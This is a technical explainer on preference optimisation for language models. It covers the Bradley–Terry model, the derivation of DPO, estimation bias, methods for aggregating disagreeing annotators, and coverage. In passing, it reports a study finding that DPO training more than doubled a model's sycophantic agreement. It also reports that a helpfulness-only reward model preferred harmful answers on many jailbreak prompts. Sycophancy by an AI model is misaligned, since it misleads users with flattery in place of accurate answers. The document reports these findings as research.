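# Preference optimisation for language models: estimating a preference distribution and correcting its biases

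## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and only then turn to comparisons. They use comparisons partly because a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds but should not assert it in half of its answers, and training on human text alone does not teach the model to know the misconception without repeating it.

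Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats preference training as an estimation problem. It fits a statistical model of the judges' choices by adjusting the language model's own parameters, so an error in the estimate directly affects the answers that users read.

### The data and the distribution behind them

A record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks the one a judge preferred. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one. The language model is a policy $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each successive token.

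The preference distribution gives, for each prompt and pair of responses, the probability that a judge drawn from a stated population prefers the first response. A single label is one draw from this distribution, and a second judge might have chosen differently. The population has to be stated because crowd workers, physicians and a particular language model using a particular rubric have different preference distributions.

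*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the mechanism that generates human labels, $g$, from the one that generates an AI judge's labels, $\hat g$. An AI judge is a language model that picks the better response in place of a person. A loss computed on AI labels is a biased substitute for the loss on human labels wherever $g$ and $\hat g$ differ. The stored records look identical whichever mechanism produced the labels. A developer who trains on AI labels is estimating $\hat g$, and needs either some human labels or a separate argument before drawing conclusions about $g$.

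### The Bradley–Terry model

Estimating a separate probability for every possible pair of responses is hopeless, so nearly all methods impose some structure. The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length treatment of the field, introduces it through latent strengths: each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces the strength with a score that can take any value, which the literature calls a reward. For two responses to a prompt, dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $p_i$ gives

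$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An equivalent statement is that the log-odds of preferring $y_1$, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, equal the difference of the two rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model restricts how preferences across different pairs can relate. Score differences add up along a chain, so if judges prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, the model requires them to prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. The model does not fit a population with those first two preferences that prefers A to C by only 3 to 1, or one in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

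### Training in two stages

The older route from comparisons to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in a form that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits to Paul Christiano and colleagues' work of 2017. The developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The fit is by maximum likelihood: choose the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded labels are most probable, which means minimising

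$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the second stage the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

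The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

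The second stage takes more computation than the first because it requires sampling responses from the model throughout training. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward, and training can be unstable. DPO removes the second stage, as the derivation below shows.

### Deriving DPO

Fix a prompt and let $r$ be any reward function. Writing out the KL term and taking $-\beta$ outside, the second-stage objective becomes

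$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it sums to $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and not to 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ repairs this and defines a proper policy,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

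and the objective turns into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. In words, it takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$.

This closed form was known before DPO. It is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it cheaply. The new step was to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

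$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So every policy has a reward for which it would be optimal, and the first term on the right is its implicit reward. The second term still contains $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. In the subtraction $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

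$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The probability of a label now depends only on two policies, and the developer can evaluate both. With a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, the difference of implicit rewards inside $\sigma$ equals $\beta\, m_\theta$, where

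$$m_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

measures how much further the trained policy leans towards the chosen response than the reference policy does. Applying maximum likelihood to the recorded labels yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big].$$

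This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering, so a pair already ordered correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

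Writing rewards in this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preference distribution and the same optimal policy, so they can be treated as equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy.

### What the derivation assumes

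The claim that DPO recovers the policy that two-stage training aims at depends on three assumptions. The first, which DPO inherits from RLHF, is that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward. The second is that the policy class can represent any distribution over responses. A real network shares parameters across prompts and cannot do this, so the DPO minimum can miss the best policy the network could have reached. This assumption plays a different role in the two methods because only DPO uses one network as both the policy and the reward model. The third is that the data are sufficient, both in the number of labels and in which responses they compare.

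### One pair, worked through

Suppose 100 judges compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 80 choose A. Under Bradley–Terry, the only unknown is the reward difference $d = r(A) - r(B)$, and the log-likelihood of the votes is $80\log\sigma(d) + 20\log\sigma(-d)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $80\,\sigma(-d) = 20\,\sigma(d)$, so $\sigma(d) = 0.8$ and $d = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. At this solution, each of the 80 votes for A contributes $0.2$ to the gradient and each of the 20 votes for B contributes $-0.8$, so the totals of $16$ and $-16$ cancel.

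If the reference policy gives A and B probability one half each and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy must satisfy $\log\frac{\pi(A)}{0.5} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{0.5} = 1.386$. That makes A four times as probable as B, so the policy answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. The implicit rewards are $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$ and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$. A reward model could assign 1.386 and 0. Both of these rewards are higher than the implicit ones by 0.916, which is $\log Z(x)$ for $Z(x) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$.

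The policy matches the vote only because of these settings. With a reference policy of 90/10, the same votes would give odds of 36 to 1, or 97% for A, and a $\beta$ below 1 makes the policy more lopsided than the vote. It is also not clear that anyone wants the two to match. If half the judges favour the answer containing the misconception, this policy will still assert it half the time. Comparisons improve on imitation only to the extent that judges choose better answers than the average writer writes, or that the developer makes the policy favour the majority's choice more strongly than the vote does.

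Suppose that, for the same pair, 80% of the population prefers A, and that many fresh groups of 100 judges are asked to choose. The observed share preferring A would vary between groups with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the square of this standard deviation is the estimator's variance. The observed shares would average exactly 80%, so the observed share has no bias as an estimator of the true share. The log-odds would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and, because they are a curved function of the share, would average about 0.02 above the true value of 1.386 (leaving aside unanimous votes, which give infinite log-odds but practically never happen with 100 judges). This small estimation bias shrinks as the number of judges grows.

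An estimator is consistent if it converges to its target as data accumulate. With 10,000 judges, the standard deviation of the share falls to 0.4 points and that of the log-odds to 0.025. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a general version of this result for reward models. If Bradley–Terry holds and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the sum of squared errors in the estimated reward differences over all $n$ training pairs stays below a bound that depends on the size of the class of candidate reward functions but not on $n$. The average squared error per pair therefore goes to zero as $n$ grows. The guarantee covers pairs like those in the data, but not responses that nobody compared.

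Collecting more labels does not remove the bias when they come from the wrong source. If an AI judge picks A in 90% of draws where people pick it in 80%, the estimated log-odds converge to 2.197 and the policy to 90/10 as labels accumulate. The estimator is consistent for the AI judge's preference distribution but biased for the human one. This persistent bias is the kind that matters most in what follows.

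A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. This cannot happen to the Bradley–Terry model with a single pair of responses, because one reward difference can match any split of votes short of unanimity. It can happen with three responses. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 80 to 20, no set of rewards matches the votes, because the model's log-odds must sum to zero around the cycle. The maximum-likelihood fit sets all three rewards equal, so it estimates 50% for every pair when the true figure is 80%, however many votes are collected.

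A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The rewards 1.386 and 0 predict the same votes as 11.386 and 10, so comparisons never identify the level of the reward. This does not matter for DPO, since both versions imply the same policy. A more serious failure occurs when judges compare A with B but never compare C with either, because no number of votes then determines C's reward relative to the others. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition that, for a fixed list of items, the estimated scores are identifiable up to an added constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. The graph in the 80/20 example is strongly connected, since A and B each win some votes. After a 100–0 vote it would not be, and the likelihood would keep rising as $d$ went to infinity.

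Ford proved identifiability and large-sample results for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the theory from there to settings with very sparse comparisons. All of this theory concerns something like a tournament, in which a fixed set of players meet repeatedly. It does not carry over directly to language-model data, where most prompt–response pairs occur once and a single network has to assign rewards to all of them. In this setting, the network's tendency to treat similar text similarly connects one comparison to another, and that tendency is much harder to check than a graph of comparisons.

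### Where developers use DPO now

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, covering film-review sentiment, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue. On summaries, with GPT-4 as evaluator, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. These experiments are now of historical interest, and current evidence comes from model reports. Most of those reports are by developers who publish their recipes, so they provide little evidence about closed laboratories.

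DPO is a routine stage of training among those developers. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the key components of modern post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained with all three, in that order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise starts DPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint and uses one of Olmo 3's preference datasets. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports DPO on more than 200,000 pairs.

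DPO has no settled place in the training sequence. *Thomson* (2026) replaces a standalone fine-tuning stage with two rounds of DPO, because plain fine-tuning quickly eroded the model's general abilities. *Limite 1B* (2026) runs a single epoch of DPO, with 140 updates of 128 pairs, straight after distilling the model from a larger one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open Swiss model, places DPO after reinforcement learning. The *Olmo 3* report notes that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning.

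That report also gives the clearest measurement of what DPO adds. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average over a set of benchmarks was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning but no DPO, and 74.1 with both. These figures come from a single evaluation run, so differences of about a point deserve some caution. In *Apertus 1.5*, the preference stage raised the developers' benchmark average from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model's preference stage, the developers used only online DPO, which samples new responses from the current policy and has a judge score them. On the larger model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers until the developers added a round of ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset before it.

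DPO can also fail for reasons that have little to do with preferences. A naive DPO run made the Instella model less accurate than it was before. Instella routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and DPO worked after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between the sub-networks.

The choice of labels matters most for estimation. No person labelled the pairs in Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5. For the *Apertus 1.5* offline dataset, 24 models of very different sizes wrote the responses, an AI judge scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt became a pair. In all 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These labels don't reflect a vote share, because the larger model always wins, as if the vote in the worked example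 had been 100 to 0. The point at which training stops then largely determines how strong a preference the model learns, whereas in the derivation the data determine this. The Olmo developers treat the amount of preference data as a setting to tune, because performance on several tasks peaks and then declines as they add more.

This may no longer count as estimating preferences. The *Olmo 3* report describes it as contrastive learning to raise capability, and it does improve benchmark results. But the DPO loss is unchanged, and it fits whatever regularity separates chosen from rejected responses, intended or not. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.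 Training only on the pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs based on model size.

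## Deciding whose preferences are to be estimated

After choosing a population, a developer still has to decide what to estimate when its members disagree. The target might be the judgements of one person, such as an editor responsible for a house style. It might also be the share of the population that would vote for each response, or the average reward people assign to it. These targets all lead to the same policy if everybody has the same reward function, but when people differ, an estimator that is unbiased for one target is biased for the others.

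### A population that splits 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of people favour response A over response B by 2 in log-odds, that the other 40% favour B by 6, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Someone from the larger group picks A in 88% of comparisons, and someone from the smaller group picks it about once in 400. A's share of the pooled vote is $0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 = 0.529$, a narrow majority. The average reward difference between A and B is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$, which favours B.

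If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy's log-odds equal the reward difference divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the possible targets lead to very different policies:

| Target | Reward of A minus reward of B | How often the policy answers A |
|---|---|---|
| One person from the larger group | 2 | 98% |
| One person from the smaller group | −6 | less than 0.001% |
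| Pooled vote | 0.118 | 56% |
| Average reward | −1.2 | 8% |

DPO on pooled labels converges to 56%, which is correct for a developer who wants the vote. A developer who wants the average reward needs 8%, and collecting more labels will not move the estimate towards it. The two figures differ because $\sigma$ is nearly flat for large reward differences. Raising the smaller group's preference from 3 to 6 in log-odds doubles its contribution to the average reward but moves the pooled vote by less than 2 percentage points.

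*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to one step of the DPO derivation. With several types of user, the likelihood is right for the average reward only if the average over users of $\sigma$ of the reward difference is close to $\sigma$ of the average reward difference. In the example, the first is 0.529 and the second is 0.231.

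They also argue for making the average reward the target. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining people's rewards should rank the responses the same way whatever those constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards do this, and equal weights give the average. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group does not. For example, if the larger group's rewards for responses A and B are 2 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0 and 6, then adding 10 to both of the larger group's rewards makes B the winner, and adding 10 to both of the smaller group's makes A the winner, although neither change affects any votes.

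### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

With more than two responses, it is less obvious what pooled training estimates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answer this for any case of hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate responses, they define the Borda count of response $a$ as

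$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b),$$

where $p$ is the pooled probability of preferring $a$ to $b$. This is the average rate at which $a$ beats the candidates, and up to rescaling it is the score used in a well-known voting rule of the same name. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs ranks the responses exactly by Borda count.

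The reason is visible in the condition for a maximum-likelihood fit. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a \succ b),$$

so the fitted rewards must reproduce each response's total of wins. The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$, and every response faces the same list of opponents, so a higher Borda count means a higher fitted reward. Nothing here requires the population to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues carry the result over to DPO, where the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ follows the order of the Borda counts.

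This ranking often agrees with the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it does so when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The two can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, although the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

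Unlike its average reward, a response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with two groups of equal size and three responses. One group's rewards for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the first two responses appear equally often in the data, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% changes DPO's top choice from the second response to the first, even with unlimited labels. In another of their examples, one group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly favours medium ones. Medium length wins the Borda count but loses on average reward. It gets only about 50.3% of votes against each alternative, so only a small $\beta$ would produce a pronounced preference for it.

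To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The rewards are estimates from a choice model, so the counts are best read as a sign that reversals aren't confined to contrived examples.

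The hidden context can also be the instructions given to annotators. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the model trained on both for 25.1%.

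Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variance in reward on the separate parts but only 53% on the combined data. That drop would alert a developer who didn't know about the two sets of instructions. In a second version, ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their reward distribution reduced the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

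### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (They call it $\beta$, but it is not the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 4 guarantees a quarter of the best achievable average utility.

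Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee less than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ once $\kappa$ is large. Their proof builds a population in which every pair of responses ties. With $\kappa = 5$, for instance, let about 20% of people get utility 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 80% get 0.1 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it.

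Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same distance of the reference would beat in more than half of the comparisons. Without the distance limit, such a policy is called a maximal lottery in social choice theory, the study of voting rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats maximal lotteries as a way to work from majority margins without first inferring a reward.

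Two-stage RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis, and both do worse than Nash learning. Without a limit on distance from the reference policy, they select the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues bounded its distortion by a quantity that grows with $\kappa^2$, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since reduced the bound to twice the unavoidable minimum. At $\kappa = 5$, the new bound guarantees about 20% of the best average utility, compared with 39% for Nash learning.

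Limiting the policy's distance from the reference policy greatly increases the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO, which can then grow exponentially in $\kappa$ and is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. In the construction behind the exponential result, most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted rewards of the two responses it does give depend mainly on how often each is preferred to the rare one, and the fit ranks the two in the wrong order. These results are all worst cases, and they don't measure how much utility is lost on a typical dataset.

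### The case for vote shares

A developer can reasonably reply that the vote was the right target. Averaging rewards treats a unit of log-odds as worth the same to everyone, but log-odds measure how consistently a person chooses. The smaller group in the example may care three times as much as the larger one, or it may be applying a rule, such as "pick the shorter answer", with few mistakes. An annotator who never deviates from such a rule has infinite log-odds and would dominate any average, whereas a vote limits each person's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who show that Borda count can harm a minority with a lot at stake, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

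The bounds partly support this reply. When voters always rank candidates strictly by utility, the Borda rule has unlimited distortion. Alipour and Goyal show that when choices are noisy, the Borda rule's loss doesn't depend on the number of candidates, and they present this as theoretical support for methods that aggregate pairwise comparisons. Shirali and colleagues concede that how to aggregate preferences is a social and policy question, and that in some settings it may be better to define objectives through choice probabilities because a reward function may not exist.

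I think vote shares are a good target for matters like tone or length, where everyone has a similar amount at stake. They are hard to defend in cases like the grant example.

Pooled DPO reproduces the shares only approximately when there are more than two responses, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations is generally not a Bradley–Terry population. Neither target removes a bias that all annotators have in common. A small $\beta$ can also reduce the probability of the losing side's answer to almost zero.

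### What anonymous comparisons leave open

A developer who prefers the average reward needs different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, no matter how many comparisons it has. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, explain that an even vote might come from people who each choose at random, from two equal camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer. These cases call for different responses (averaging out the noise, personalising the model, and asking a better question, respectively), but anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise argues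 that developers should ask whether a label reflects any stable preference before asking how to aggregate it.

Two changes to data collection fill the gap. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, because lasting differences in preference make different people disagree but don't make one person change their answer. In the 60/40 population, two people chosen at random disagree about A and B 49.8% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers only 12.8% of the time. If everyone were choosing at random with the same probabilities, the two rates would be equal. The method assumes that the second answer is a fresh draw, so annotators who remember their first answer will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic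 data.

### Three options in place of two

Another remedy keeps the annotators anonymous and changes the question they are asked. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights $w$ that vary between people. If half the population has weights $w$ and the other half $-w$, every pairwise vote splits 50–50, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. This split is the same for every $w$, including zero, so one comparison per person cannot identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people.

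Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal a division in their preferences that pairwise votes miss. Suppose half of a population has rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for a short, a medium and a long answer, and the other half has the reverse. All three pairwise votes tie. When people instead pick their favourite of the three, the shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. The medium answer's low share distinguishes this population from one with no preferences, which would also tie on every pair but give each answer a third of the choices.

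The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometric work by Fox and colleagues (2012), shows that the whole distribution of people's weights is identifiable, along with the average reward, under certain conditions. The features must vary enough, the weights must be independent of the prompts and responses people see, and the distribution of weights must not have very heavy tails. The result also relies on the assumed form of each person's choices, and extending it beyond linear rewards remains an open problem. Many varied binary comparisons from each person would work too, but the number required grows with the number of features, which is very large for any realistic reward model.

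### Linking labels to people

If a dataset records which labels came from the same person, a developer can correct the DPO loss directly. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion to the likelihood,

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average reward difference and $V$ is its variance across people. Two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate $V$. In their small synthetic test, the correction moved the policy towards the one that maximises average reward.

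The approximation is less reliable when people disagree strongly. In the 60/40 population, the best fit puts B ahead by 1.30, close to the true 1.2. But a second fit, with A ahead by 0.65, predicts the pooled vote almost as well, and training that starts from the reference policy moves towards the second fit.

If every type of user labels every pair, keeping only the unanimous pairs recovers the average reward difference exactly. Suppose a panel of three people from the larger group and two from the smaller one compares A with B. The log-odds of a unanimous vote for A, relative to a unanimous vote for B, are $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 6 = -6$, and dividing by five people gives the average reward difference of −1.2. But such a panel is unanimous only about once in 590 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard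 every pair on which the types disagree.

They tested the unanimous-pairs loss on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three simulated types of user who differed in how long they liked responses to be. The trained policy's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew labels until the three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for this extra labelling. If the types are known, a method that needs less labelling is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data using those averages and run ordinary DPO.

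### EM-DPO and MinMax-DPO

Often the developer knows which labels share an annotator but not which annotators think alike. EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, estimates the groups and their policies together. It starts with $K$ copies of the fine-tuned model and alternates between two steps. One step computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$,

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})},$$

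where $\eta_k$ is the group's current share of the population and $P_k$ is the probability that its policy gives to each of the annotator's choices. The other step retrains each policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's labels by $\gamma_{i,k}$, and updates the shares. In the 60/40 population, with both groups' preferences known, one vote for B would place an annotator in the smaller group with 85% probability. Further votes would sharpen the estimate.

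EM-DPO's results are mixed. In one simulation, two personalities were exactly opposed and a third was unrelated, and each simulated user made a single choice. For the opposed pair, EM-DPO predicted held-out choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when trained on binary comparisons, and 58.4% for both when trained on three-way choices. The improvement supports the theory, but training on known types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Another test used simulated respondents from four countries, with 32 survey questions each. EM-DPO's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of ordinary DPO's and was lower for two of the countries, although EM-DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins.

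A developer who has to deploy one model still needs to combine the groups. The same paper proposes MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by not having its own best policy. Regret is a difference between two rewards of the same group, so it cancels out the arbitrary constants that undermine the worst-off rule. In the 60/40 population, if we ignore the KL penalty, the larger group loses 2 whenever the policy answers B, and the smaller group loses 6 whenever it answers A. The policy minimises the largest regret by answering A 25% of the time. This calculation ignores group sizes, so a group of 1% would affect the result as much as a group of 40%.

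In the experiments, a lightweight version repeatedly increased the weight of whichever groups had the most regret. It reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

Methods that link labels to people depend on records that developers often lack. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that the Anthropic dataset draws on roughly 115 annotators and does not include information about who labelled which pair. PRISM and Community Alignment, whose creators recruited for diversity, do include this information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that PRISM covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A developer using the Anthropic data can fit the pooled vote but has no annotator records to help correct it towards the average reward.

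## Choosing which responses are compared

Preference labels give direct information only about the responses that judges compared. The DPO loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so minimising it makes the implicit reward accurate on similar pairs. But training moves the policy away from whatever produced those responses, so an estimate of preferences can have a small average error on the dataset and a large one on the responses that the trained policy writes for users.

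### Coverage

Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the sampling policy, the distribution that the compared responses came from. It may be the reference policy, a mixture of other models or a group of human writers. Coverage is the extent to which these responses include the ones that the trained policy will produce. A common measure is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

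where a large $C$ means poor coverage. If $e(x,y)$ is the error in a response's estimated reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,e^2\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^2\big].$$

Suppose long answers make up 1% of the data and half of the trained policy's output, a ratio of 50. If all of the error falls on the long answers, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over the data becomes about 0.7 over the policy's output.

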